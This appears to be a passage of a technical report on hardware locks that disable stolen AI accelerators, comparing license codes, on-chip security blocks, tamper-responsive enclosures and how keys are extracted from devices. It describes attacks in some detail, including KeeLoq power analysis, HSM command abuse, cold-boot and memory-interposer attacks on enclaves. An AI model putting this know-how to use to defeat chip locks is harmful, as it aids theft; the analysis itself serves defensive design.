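Anyone can hash forward to codes the chip has already used, but finding tomorrow's code means reversing the hash.

The stored value is public but must not return to an earlier one, because a thief who restored last year's value could replay a year of recorded codes. Lamport considered the same problem for a computer that restarts from an old backup, and proposed that the computer skip ahead and demand a later password. That relies on the operator wanting the check to succeed, which a thief does not, so the chip needs memory that cannot return to an earlier state. The factory can fix *H*<sup>1825</sup>(*x*) permanently and add 1,825 fuses as a counter, so that the chip doesn't have to burn a new 256-bit value into fuses each day. After *c* codes, the chip hashes the next one *c* + 1 times, compares the result with the fixed value, and burns one more fuse. This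 takes about as many fuses as Petrie's nonce counter.

One code yields all the earlier ones, so an issuer can authorize 30 days by sending only the thirtieth code, which the owner hashes repeatedly to get the other 29. *T/Key* (Kogan, Manohar and Boneh, 2017) describes an attack on S/Key that exploits this property, in which an impostor tricks the user into revealing a code from further along the chain. A dishonest chip owner could similarly report that a chip has used 900 codes when it has used 100. If the issuer believes the report and sends code 901, the owner can unlock 801 days of work. The issuer must therefore keep its own record of each chip's position in the chain.

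Kogan and colleagues note two further weaknesses of S/Key. First, unused codes never expire, so codes stored beside a stolen chip work just as spare licenses do. T/Key fixes this by tying each link to a 30-second interval, but this requires knowing the time. Second, S/Key uses the same hash function for every link, which makes a long chain easier to break than a single hash because an attacker's guess can succeed by matching any link. A chain of 1,825 links loses roughly 11 bits of security, which is tolerable for a 256-bit hash. T/Key avoids most of the loss by mixing the link's position and a random number specific to the user into every hash, and a chip could do the same with its device number.

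Each code in a hash chain also grants only what the manufacturer decided when it built the chip, whereas a signed license can include an amount, an expiration date or a minimum firmware version.

### Shared bits without cryptography

Petrie wanted some blocks to stay secure even if every cryptographic method failed. He proposed storing 10,000 random bits in a block and giving the issuer a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid license consists of the bits at those positions, which the block compares with its own.

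Each license reveals 50 bits of the secret to anyone who records it. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses over five years, which reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker then knows about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and has to guess the rest. He estimates that this takes 2<sup>25</sup> guesses, or about a year, because the block enforces a one-second delay per guess.

The estimate depends on what happens after a wrong guess. A year is the time needed to try every combination if the request stays the same and exactly 25 bits are unknown. If the block issues a new nonce after each failure, the attacker will sometimes get an easy request in which most of the bits are already known. The chance of success on one guess is then

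((1 + *p*) / 2)<sup>50</sup>

where *p* is the share of the 10,000 bits that the attacker knows. With half the bits known, this is 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 1.8 million, and the average wait is 20 days. A block that kept the same nonce after a wrong guess would not prevent this if the thief could restart it to get a new one.

But 100 random requests would overlap and reveal only about 3,935 different bits, which raises the average wait to about 2.2 years. The table below extends the calculation, which is not Petrie's. It assumes that the nonce selects positions at random, that the attacker has recorded every license, and that each attempt takes one second and brings a new nonce.

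| Licenses recorded | Share of bits known | Average time to guess one license |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36 million years |
| 20, random positions | 10% | about 380,000 years |
| 100, random positions | 39% | 2.2 years |
| 100, no overlap | 50% | 20 days |
| 200, random positions | 63% | 7 hours |

The last row is worrying because Petrie's figure of 100 licenses depends on the chip rarely restarting, and every restart uses up another license. If a chip lost power a few dozen times a year, the lock would be close to useless after five years. The first row shows that a hijacker who takes a chip from a truck, and so has no recorded licenses, can't succeed by guessing. A dishonest owner is the greater threat, having handled every license the chip ever received.

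A correct guess yields one license for one block, and the other blocks have different secrets, but the attacker can work on all of them at once. The design is easy to strengthen. Doubling both numbers, to 20,000 stored bits and 100 per license, raises the wait for a correct guess from 20 days to nearly 100,000 years when half the bits are known, and from 7 hours to about 21 years after 200 licenses. Neither change helps against someone who can read the stored bits directly.

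### How the codes compare

In every case in the following table, the issuer keeps its own keys or random numbers secret, so the second column covers only secrets on the device. "One way" means the issuer can send codes without first receiving anything from the chip.

| Code | Secret on the device | Must stay unaltered | Needs a clock | Works offline | Can disable one device alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
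| Time code | *K* | Clock, last step used | Yes | Yes, one way | Yes, if each chip has its own *K* |
| Counter code | *K* | Counter | No | Yes, one way | Yes, if each chip has its own *K* |
| Signed license with serial number | None | Verification key, device number, highest serial used | Only for expiration dates | Yes, one way | Yes |
| Signed nonce | None | Verification key, device number, random generator | No | Yes, with a request first | Yes, if the license includes the device number |
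| Shared-key nonce | Key | Random generator | No | Yes, with a request first | Yes, if each chip has its own key |
| "Many keys" list | None | List and record of erased entries | No | Yes, one way | Yes, if each chip has its own list |
| Hash chain | None | Starting value, position | No | Yes, one way | Yes, if each chip has its own chain |
| Shared bits | All 10,000 bits | Random generator | No | Yes, with a request first | Yes, if each chip has its own bits |

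Time codes are a poor way to disable a stolen accelerator because they require both a secret and a clock on a device the thief controls. The signed nonce is the best main code where requests can leave the site, because the chip holds no secret or spare licenses for a thief to find. Serial-numbered licenses suit sites where requests can't leave, provided the owner stores few spare licenses on the chips.

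Petrie recommends building several kinds of block into the same chip, so that an attacker who breaks one method still faces the others. A hash chain, which he doesn't consider, is a good candidate for the backup blocks. It avoids the signature mathematics that quantum computers threaten, and it stores no secrets. For the same 100 licenses it needs a fixed 256-bit value and 100 fuses, compared with 10,000 secret bits in the shared-bits design. However, it relies on a hash function, which the shared-bits design avoids, and it has to burn fuses after the chip leaves the factory, whereas the manufacturer can program all of the shared bits in a trusted facility. A thief who cut the voltage for burning fuses could reuse one code indefinitely, unless the block confirmed that the fuse had burned before it allowed any work.

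## Placing the check: firmware, security processor or circuits across the chip

When a license fails the check, firmware, a dedicated security processor, or thousands of small circuits spread across the chip can disable the accelerator. Firmware is the quickest to deliver because it can run on existing chips. The small circuits would take years to reach customers but should be the hardest to bypass, since a thief would have to alter them one at a time.

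### Firmware

In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware checks licenses and counts clock cycles after secure boot, and halts the chip when the allowance runs out. The manufacturer signs the firmware file, which includes the issuer's verification key, so secure boot would reject the file if a thief replaced the key.

Petrie chose to count clock cycles because every AI chip can do so and the lock only needs to turn the chip on or off. Slowing the chip's clock works against clock-based codes, but with a cycle count it makes the allowance last longer without giving a thief any extra work. If the chip has several clocks, as Petrie expects, the firmware can compare them and discard the remaining allowance if they don't match.

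The design is least specific about the final step. The firmware has to compare the meter with the allowance often, and a thief might find a way to avoid the comparison or disable the halt. Petrie suggests tying the comparison to an operation that the chip performs constantly. He leaves the halting mechanism to whoever implements the design, because the mechanism depends on chip details that manufacturers don't publish.

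Nvidia's chips probably have a suitable place for such firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for internal management. Some of these cores are used for the GPU System Processor, which reportedly has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. A license check there would be on the same piece of silicon as the computing circuits, so its signals would be hard for a thief to reach.

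Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought the work would be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to recognize a particular kind of workload. For chips already sold, he suggested that governments compel owners to install the update or that manufacturers make it a condition of the warranty. Owners who fear theft don't need to be compelled, but they must install the update before the chips are stolen.

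### What Nvidia documents about its chips

Petrie rated two hardware features as essential. The first is secure boot with rollback protection. The second is permanent memory that an attacker would struggle to modify, because a chip without it could request a fresh license every time it starts. He rated attestation, duplicate meters and protection against tampering as useful but less important.

Petrie infers that the H100 has both essential features from Nvidia's March 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL. The brief describes a device called CEC, which authenticates the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start, prevents rollback and can revoke keys. He reasons that rollback protection requires a secure record of the oldest permitted version. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the memory holding that record is free, and his design needs spare space to record used licenses.

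Documentation for newer chips mostly covers *confidential computing*, which protects a customer's data and code from whoever operates the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia GPUs have supported it in hardware since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A customer can turn it on with one command, but proprietary components and undocumented functions hinder outside researchers. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between these chips.

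Encrypted connections protect data from being read as it crosses the rack, but they don't limit how long a chip can run. A manufacturer adding a license check would need the secure boot, protected memory and meters that Petrie listed. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, and RAND proposed comparing readings from such counters with a maximum set by a license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined attacker, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

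All these versions rely on one program making one decision. Petrie acknowledged that his design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but he expected them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### A dedicated security processor

CNAS's January 2024 report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, current firmware and software and, where required, a current license for that particular chip. If any check failed, it would block the chip from operating, so an owner could not keep running a version with a known flaw after a repaired one was released.

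CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of complex development work to make the hardware secure enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds another four years for the chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

CNAS suggested starting with firmware on exported chips, then making the chips tamper-evident, and later making them close to tamper-proof. Tamper-evident chips depend on inspections, which hijackers would not allow. A company worried about theft would therefore have to rely on the firmware or wait for the last stage.

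CNAS put its module on the chip, but a designer could also use a separate chip next to the accelerator. In their interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) preferred a separate processor because outsiders could audit it more easily and manufacturers could reuse it with different accelerators. They considered it a serious drawback that someone who intercepted accelerators before the factory attached the processor would have chips with no lock.

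A separate processor also has to tell the accelerator that it may run. A commenter under *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* pointed out that a thief could copy this "cleared to run" signal. If the signal is a voltage on a wire, the thief can remove the processor and supply the voltage. If it is a fixed message, the thief can record and replay it.

To prevent this, the accelerator could send the processor a new random challenge each time and check the answer. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest cryptographically pairing each accelerator with one processor, so that the accelerator won't run without it. But the accelerator then needs its own circuit to check the answers. That circuit enforces the lock, and the separate processor is useful mainly for applying more complicated rules.

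Another option is to route all the accelerator's data through the security processor. Petrie and Aarne call this an *interlock*. A thief who removed the processor would cut off all the accelerator's data and instructions. They suggest building the interlock into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center, because customers can already replace that card with another manufacturer's. Amazon does so in its own servers and uses the cards to keep customers' virtual machines separate.

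The interlock works much better against a large AI project than against a thief. A project that spreads its work over thousands of chips has to use the network, but a single stolen server can run a model on its own accelerators, with its own processor feeding them data. A network-card interlock would stop that server only if the design blocked every other route into the accelerators. Covering faster connections also takes more computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing capacity, compared with about 0.5% for the slower connection to the network.

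### Security blocks across the chip

Petrie's 2025 design puts the whole check inside the accelerator and repeats it thousands of times. Each security block has four parts:

- a generator that produces a random nonce, which can need as few as 70 transistors;
- a circuit that checks the issuer's signature, with the verification key fixed in its wiring;
- a counter for the allowance, which returns to zero when the power goes off;
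- a small piece of the chip's ordinary work, which stops when the counter reaches zero.

The last part makes the block difficult to remove. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that routes data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If a thief cuts out the block, the chip loses the switch. Other blocks could do addition. When a block runs out of allowance, it stops doing its part of the work and the chip's overall computation comes out wrong.

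The chip still needs something to collect the nonces and deliver the licenses, and Petrie suggests using one of the small management processors already on Nvidia chips. The program that does this doesn't have to be trusted, because a thief who replaced it to block the messages would only halt the chip. In the firmware design, by contrast, replacing the program defeats the lock.

Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie treats this as a share of the chip's area, which is only approximately right because memory cells pack more tightly than logic and the blocks also need wiring. Even if the blocks took twice the space, they would cover about 1% of the chip.

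Fitting the blocks in is harder than their area suggests. Each block delays the signals that pass through it, so designers would have to place blocks where the delay would not slow the chip. They would also have to check that every route for data and computation passes through several blocks. Otherwise, a thief could write programs that use only routes without blocks.

Petrie states in one place that an attacker has to defeat every block and in another that defeating most of them is enough. The number needed depends on what the blocks control. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 nearly identical computing units. If 10,000 blocks were divided evenly among them, each unit would have about 52, and a thief who defeated 2,500 blocks could free a quarter of the units. Blocks that control shared parts, such as the memory controllers, would prevent this, because the freed units would still need memory.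 A sensible design would put blocks in both the computing units and the shared parts.

Using thousands of blocks also creates thousands of parts that can fail. If a chip needs all 10,000 to work and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips will stop working for lawful owners. Petrie acknowledges this risk and expects designers to control it as they do for the many other repeated circuits on a chip. This seems reasonable for manufacturing defects, since the blocks add only about 0.5% to the transistor count. A design error would be worse, because it would be in every block of every chip.

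### Toll units

The commenter who described the copied signal also proposed a similar design for commercial use. Nvidia would give GPUs away and charge customers to use them, and dozens to thousands of "toll units" on each chip would block signals until the customer paid. The commenter thought this might suit AI companies, which have less capital than Nvidia. It would also give the manufacturer a commercial reason to make the lock strong, whereas a lock built only to satisfy a regulator just adds to its costs.

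A toll unit and a security block differ in how they recognize the issuer. The toll unit picks a random word, encrypts it with its public key, and sends out the result. Only the issuer can decrypt it, so a reply containing the original word proves that the issuer sent it. But the unit stores the original word while it waits, so a thief who could read it there could send the reply without the issuer. Petrie's block avoids this weakness because knowing its nonce doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

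The commenter's proposed allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations is also too small to be practical. An H100 can do nearly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, so it would need another allowance within about a second. The commenter also describes a counter that falls with each clock tick. On that counter, the same number would last nearly six days, as in Petrie's 2024 example.

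The comment's advice on physical layout is more useful. It warns that a careless design might let a thief smear solder across a whole counter and hold it at a high voltage, so that the counter never runs down. The unit should stop the chip whenever a large patch of circuitry is stuck at one voltage, which would force the thief to work at the scale of individual transistors. Petrie's blocks have a similar defense: the security transistors are right next to the ones that do useful work, so a clumsy change damages the chip.

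Yonatan Cale, who wrote the original post, doubted that turning off a GPU required so many units. He preferred one checker on the chip that could run new programs signed by the manufacturer, so that new kinds of limits could be added later. The commenter asked why someone running GPUs in an underground bunker would install a more restrictive program. Cale answered that the issuer could refuse to authorize any chip that hadn't installed it. That works, but a lock against theft has only one rule to enforce, and fixed circuits can enforce it without giving an attacker any software to exploit.

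### Sealing the accelerator in an enclosure

The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) project instead puts the accelerator, its memory and a security processor together in a box that reacts to being opened. In the interim report, a conducting mesh surrounds the contents, and sensors detect cutting or drilling by measuring changes in the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden heat or unusual voltages, and a battery keeps them working when the box is unplugged.

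When the sensors detect an attack, the box erases its secrets and destroys the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do the second:

- capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip;
- thousands or millions of one-way fuses, built into the chip so that it can't work after they change;
- nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

The fuses must be part of the chip's design, but a manufacturer could add capacitors to an existing accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes the destruction optional, so a box might only erase its secrets. This would protect a customer's data, but it might not stop a thief from using the accelerator, which can compute without those secrets once the security processor is bypassed. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware with a key that is erased when someone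 opens the box. However, one leaked copy of the unencrypted firmware would defeat that protection on every chip.

Boxes of this kind already protect smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM model, and they think nation-states could probably defeat even the best. A thief who keeps a stolen chip usually has plenty of time to attack it, and a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) raised the concern that conventional protections for FlexHEG hardware are limited when an attacker has unlimited time.

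AI accelerators also give off much more heat than the devices in those boxes. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that even a solid copper wall 2 centimeters thick, carrying 700 watts from a chip the size of an H100, would leave the chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. They suggest circulating liquid inside the box and passing its heat to a second liquid outside, or blowing air through a metal foam that blocks an attacker's tools.

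### Cale's objections to self-destruction

In his post, Cale mainly argued against boxes that destroy their contents. He thought deciding when to destroy a chip was much harder than destroying it. If the cooling in a data center fails, the chips get hot, and a box that treats heat as a sign of attack might destroy them. If the designer makes the sensors less sensitive, an attacker can experiment more without triggering them.

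One fault can affect a whole building, and destroying 10,000 accelerators worth $35,000 each would cost $350 million, about 30 times the value of the Oakland load. An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately, for instance by sabotaging the cooling. Cale imagined an executive who abandons the protection after replacing the whole data center five times.

The interim report's answer is incomplete. It says that the false-alarm rate will depend on how engineers adjust the sensors, and that they should test it thoroughly. The battery makes false alarms harder to avoid. In the report's design, losing battery power triggers destruction, because otherwise a thief could wait for the battery to run down. A lawful owner who stores a chip for too long could therefore lose it. The project's memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggests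 supplying power during shipment, much as refrigerated trucks do for food.

Cale's second objection was maintenance. If nobody is allowed to open the box, the owner may have to throw away an expensive accelerator because of a minor fault. If the box opens with a key, a fault in the lock or its power supply could lock out even authorized technicians. Petrie and colleagues propose putting one accelerator in each box, so technicians can replace a faulty one as they do now. This keeps the data center running but still wastes the accelerator unless a trusted workshop can open the box.

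Larger boxes would be quicker to design but harder to maintain. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a sealed box of eight has a 34% chance of at least one failure in a year, and a box of 72 has a more than 97% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, which would work if other accelerators can easily take over from a failed one.

Cale also doubted that designers could find every important bug before building thousands of boxes, and asked what would happen if an attacker obtained the full design. FlexHEG's designers want to publish the design for others to check, so its security can't depend on secrecy. That is a demanding standard because makers of physical protections commonly rely on secrecy, as Petrie and Aarne observe.

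He thought the problem was much easier inside a guarded data center. Guards and cameras can detect a break-in, so the box only has to delay the attacker and can be simple enough to repair. This doesn't help with chips stolen from trucks, where most thefts by criminal gangs have occurred.

For a lock against theft, these objections favor security blocks over self-destroying boxes. Petrie's blocks can include detectors that set the allowance to zero when they sense an attack on the voltage, so after a false alarm the owner needs a new license rather than a new chip. But for international agreements, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* prefers an enclosed processor where the stakes are high, because the blocks are exposed across the chip with no protective boundary around them. That exposure would matter more if the blocks held secrets, and in Petrie's main version they hold none. A manufacturer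 could still add an enclosure that slows an attacker without destroying anything.

### What exists in 2026

The nearest commercial precedent is still Intel On Demand, which RAND called commercially viable when it proposed a similar system for GPUs in 2024. RAND's version would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when the license expired, but a customer who doesn't buy an Intel On Demand license still has a working processor without the extra functions. Unlocking a stolen accelerator is worth far more than unlocking those functions, so Intel's product is evidence that hardware licensing can be practical, but not that it can resist a well-equipped thief.

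In August 2024, the FlexHEG team was building a proof of concept from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit. The team did not intend this device to meet all of the project's security requirements. Another FlexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use in detail, which could help identify the work the accelerator is doing, but the prototype doesn't lock it. The project's memo had expressed hope that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

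In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, so the table compares the placements as proposed designs. The development times are their proponents' estimates and exclude the time needed to replace older chips.

| Placement | Can it go on existing chips? | Estimated time | Already built | Still on paper |
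|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Yes, if the manufacturer signs it | 3 to 6 months | Secure boot and rollback protection on the H100 | The license check |
| Security processor | Only as an added part, which is easier to remove | 18 months to 4 years | Security processors for other purposes | A module hardened against thieves |
| Security blocks or toll units | No | 1 to 4 years | Designs for the signature checker and random generator | A complete block in an accelerator |
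| Self-destroying enclosure | Possibly | Several years for high security | Boxes for small cryptographic devices; a basic AI prototype | A secure box for a data-center accelerator |

Petrie and Aarne cite an investigation by Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, suggesting that chips stay useful for the most advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears. This delay is a serious problem for a government that wants to control all such work, but a company protecting its own shipments benefits from the first locked chip it buys.

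Some of the testing could start before anyone builds a new chip. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips, which are the features a firmware lock would rely on.

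## How a checking secret is extracted from a device

Four of the codes compared earlier require the chip to store a checking secret, and a thief who extracted it could forge licenses. Researchers have extracted similar secrets from garage-door receivers, bank security modules and current server processors, in several cases with less than $1,000 of equipment.

### Where the secret can sit

Petrie would store the keys for his shared-key blocks in *antifuses*, tiny links on the chip that a high voltage permanently turns from insulators into conductors. A key stored this way remains on the chip without power, so a thief can unplug the chip and search for the key with no time limit.

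Flash memory also keeps its contents without power, and an issuer could replace a key in flash after a leak. But erasing flash doesn't reliably destroy the old data. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, says that in 2005 Sergei Skorobogatov found a way to recover data from microcontrollers' flash memory even after several erasures.

Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in *hardware security modules* (HSMs), sealed computers that store keys in battery-powered memory and erase them when someone opens the case. A key kept in the same memory for years can burn in, meaning that it leaves a lasting trace there. In one module that had used the same master keys for some years, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values when it powered on, which was enough to recover the keys. At that rate, a 56-bit key, the length used in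 the older DES cipher, would have about six wrong bits, and an attacker would have only about 32 million combinations of six bits to try. A 256-bit key would have about 26 wrong bits and roughly 2<sup>118</sup> combinations, so it is much safer unless the attacker can tell which bits are doubtful.

The other weakness is cold. Below about −20°C, this kind of memory keeps its contents for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for minutes. That gives an attacker time to cut into the case and move the memory chips to another machine. Good modules therefore have temperature alarms, but cold during shipping can set them off. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived. An accelerator that lost its checking secret this way would reject every later license, which would be useful if it had been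 stolen but would also disable one shipped legitimately by air.

A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) derives the secret from small manufacturing differences between transistors, which even the manufacturer cannot copy from one chip to another. The circuit regenerates the value each time the chip needs it, so an unpowered chip contains no stored key. Petrie mentions PUFs as an alternative to antifuses for the shared-bits blocks. The issuer would have to measure each chip's value at the factory and keep a copy. A PUF protects the secret only at rest, because the value appears as ordinary bits on the chip's wires whenever the chip uses it.

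### How an attacker reaches it

The most direct method is to open the package and look at the circuits or touch them with a probe. According to *Tamper Resistance*, an attacker who can watch a single bit position of the data while a chip computes RSA, DES or AES can work out the key without finding where the chip stores it. Makers of early security modules encased the electronics in hard resin, but a patient attacker could scrape it away with a knife and put a probe on a chip. Makers later embedded fine wires in the resin so that cutting one would erase the keys. In 2018, Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose the battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a login device for bank customers, while the chip was still running.

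An accelerator is harder to probe than any of these. Petrie points out that chips made with processes below 7 nanometers have features smaller than most ion-beam tools can resolve. He is discussing circuit editing, but the same limit should apply to placing a probe. A key stored in fuses gets less protection from this limit if the fuses are larger than the surrounding logic, as they often are.

An attacker can use side channels to extract a secret while leaving the chip intact. The chip's power use, timing and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and the attacker measures these variations from outside. With fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip during a calculation, for instance with a voltage spike, and compares the wrong answer with the right one to narrow down the key. Petrie's glitch detectors set a block's allowance to zero, but that alone doesn't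 prevent this attack, because the attacker wants the wrong answer, not the allowance. A block that holds a secret should also check its result before releasing anything.

Software flaws can expose a secret without any measurement. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on computer security, lists two such flaws in AMD's server processors. CacheWarp, published in 2023, was the first attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's encrypted virtual machines using software alone. In February 2025, Google reported that AMD processors used a weak hash to check signatures on their microcode, the processor's lowest layer of instructions. Attackers could use this to load malicious microcode. A manufacturer can usually fix a software flaw with an update, but a thief who has the chip won't install it.

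### KeeLoq: one key in every receiver

KeeLoq, used in car keys and garage doors, is the closest thing to a field test of a rolling code with a shared secret. Each remote control contains a counter that goes up with each button press. The remote encrypts a 32-bit message containing the counter (16 or 18 bits), a fixed identifying value (10 or 12 bits) and the requested function (4 bits). The receiver decrypts the message and compares the counter with the last one it accepted. If the new value is at most 16 ahead, the door opens. If it is between 17 and about 32,000 ahead, the user has to press the button twice. The receiver ignores all other codes, including old ones, so replaying a used code fails.

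In 2008, a team at Ruhr University Bochum extracted the keys by measuring power use. *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) called the result a complete break. *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* (Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2009) described how the attack developed over about two years.

The cipher scrambles the message in 528 rounds. In each round it shifts a 32-bit register by one place and mixes in one bit of the 64-bit key. A circuit uses more power when more of its bits change, so the researchers predicted the power use of a round as

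predicted power = number of bits that differ between *y*<sub>*i*</sub> and *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the content of the register after round *i*. The encrypted message, which the remote broadcasts, reveals the register after the last round. Working backward, the researchers guessed a few key bits at a time, computed the prediction for every guess, and compared it with their recordings. The correct guess matches best. Wrong guesses that differ by one bit match almost as well, so the researchers kept several of the best candidates and discarded the bad ones in later rounds.

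A recording of the chip's power use during one encryption is called a trace. With the best equipment, the team needed six traces to get the key from a remote with a chip in a large package, and at most 30 for a chip in a smaller package that uses less power. With a slower oscilloscope, 60 traces were enough. Schneier's *KeeLoq Still Broken* quotes the researchers' summary, which says that getting the key takes less than an hour for a remote and less than a day for a receiver.

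The receiver was the more valuable target because it contained the manufacturer key, which was the same in every receiver in the product line. A garage-door receiver has to learn new remotes after it leaves the factory, so in its learning mode it computes a remote's individual key from the manufacturer key and the remote's serial number. The receivers ran the cipher as software on a cheap microcontroller, and the time per round varied with the data. The traces therefore drifted out of alignment, and the team needed about 10,000 of them to recover the full key. After the program code appeared on the internet, the researchers found that the same irregular timing revealed the key directly, so they could read it from a single trace.

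An attacker who had the manufacturer key no longer had to measure anything. The serial number is sent unencrypted with each code, so the attacker could compute the individual key of any remote in the product line. According to a news report forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Want to drive a Jaguar?* (Kelm, 2008), intercepting two transmissions was enough to clone a remote and get into the car. The report lists Chrysler, Fiat, General Motors, Honda, Toyota, Volvo, Volkswagen and others as users of the system. Indesteege et al. (2008) wrote more cautiously that several carmakers "supposedly use, or have used" it. Each manufacturer key worked only for one manufacturer's product line.

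A better cipher would not have prevented this. KeeLoq had mathematical weaknesses, which Bogdanov first published in 2007, but Paar and colleagues stressed that power analysis works in principle on any symmetric cipher whose implementation isn't protected against it. They also expected that even if designers closed the power leak, an attacker could fairly easily inject faults into KeeLoq's cheap microcontrollers, though they had not yet tried this themselves.

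In a chip lock, the accelerator is the receiver. If every accelerator of a given model had the same secret, a thief could buy one, measure it for as long as necessary and unlock all the others, so the cost per chip *c* in the earlier cost test would fall almost to zero. The remotes show that individual keys are not enough. If extracting a key from an accelerator also took an hour, a smuggler with twenty workbenches could get through the nearly 17,000 accelerators in Supermicro's disputed servers in about five weeks. An hour is probably too low, because an accelerator is much noisier and more complicated than a remote, but a locked accelerator does no other work while it checks a license, which removes much of the noise.

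### Security modules and TPMs

A designer might try to avoid these attacks by putting the secret in a separate chip made for the purpose. The best evidence on such chips comes from IBM's 4758, an HSM and the first commercial product to get the US government's highest rating for tamper resistance. It had a sheet of overlapping conducting lines around its core, metal shielding inside the sheet, and a filtered power supply to keep side-channel signals from leaking out. Anderson and his students attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to break its hardware.

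The 4758 ran a banking program that accepted commands from the computer it was plugged into. Researchers found that a programmer with access to that computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the module leak PINs or keys. Most of the flaws came from compatibility with older equipment. *Tamper Resistance* describes worse problems in other modules. In the Luna CA3, researchers found code that let them introduce a key without authentication and use it to authorize the export of live keys. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a memory error in a Gemalto SafeNet module by testing the free-standing emulator in its software development kit. They used the error to install their own firmware on a real module, and that firmware could download all the module's secrets.

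A *trusted platform module* (TPM) is a cheaper security chip found in laptops and servers, where it supports secure boot and disk encryption. Some systems use the TPM only to limit guesses at the disk password. After a correct guess, the TPM copies the disk key into the computer's main memory, and the processor uses it to decrypt the disk. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker can chill that memory with a freezing spray, restart the computer with a small program and read the key. A TPM used for chip licenses would have to do the whole calculation internally, so that the secret never left it.

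These results favor building a lock as a fixed circuit that accepts one kind of message, rather than as a general security processor with many commands. They also affect how a buyer should read a certificate. Level 4 is the highest under the US standard, and *Tamper Resistance* describes a huge gap between it and level 3, whose devices experts could often break easily. IBM's 1991 classification divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations. Outsiders now rent the equipment that only organizations used to own, and a gang with a truckload of stolen accelerators could do the same.

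### Reading keys from the memory bus

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), the parts of a processor that run confidential computing. A TEE encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The main versions for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. All three attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker access the traffic between them.

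The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article, identifies deterministic encryption as the root cause of all three attacks. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

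The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads data passing along the wires without altering it. The attacker builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known contents, then uses it to look up the ciphertexts that appear while the processor signs a report. The attack recovered the SGX attestation key, which signs the processor's reports about what it is running. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost at less than $1,000 for second-hand parts.

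Battering RAM uses an interposer that alters address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells, which lets the attacker read and write protected data through the second address. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind the attack, says that the interposer costs less than 50 euros and requires only limited access to the server's motherboard. According to the abstract of the researchers' Black Hat talk, reposted by cysecstream (2026), they extracted the SGX provisioning key, which Intel's attestation depends on, and completely bypassed attestation on up-to-date AMD systems. Battering RAM avoids the check that Intel and AMD added after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, because that check looks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts and Battering RAM creates them later.

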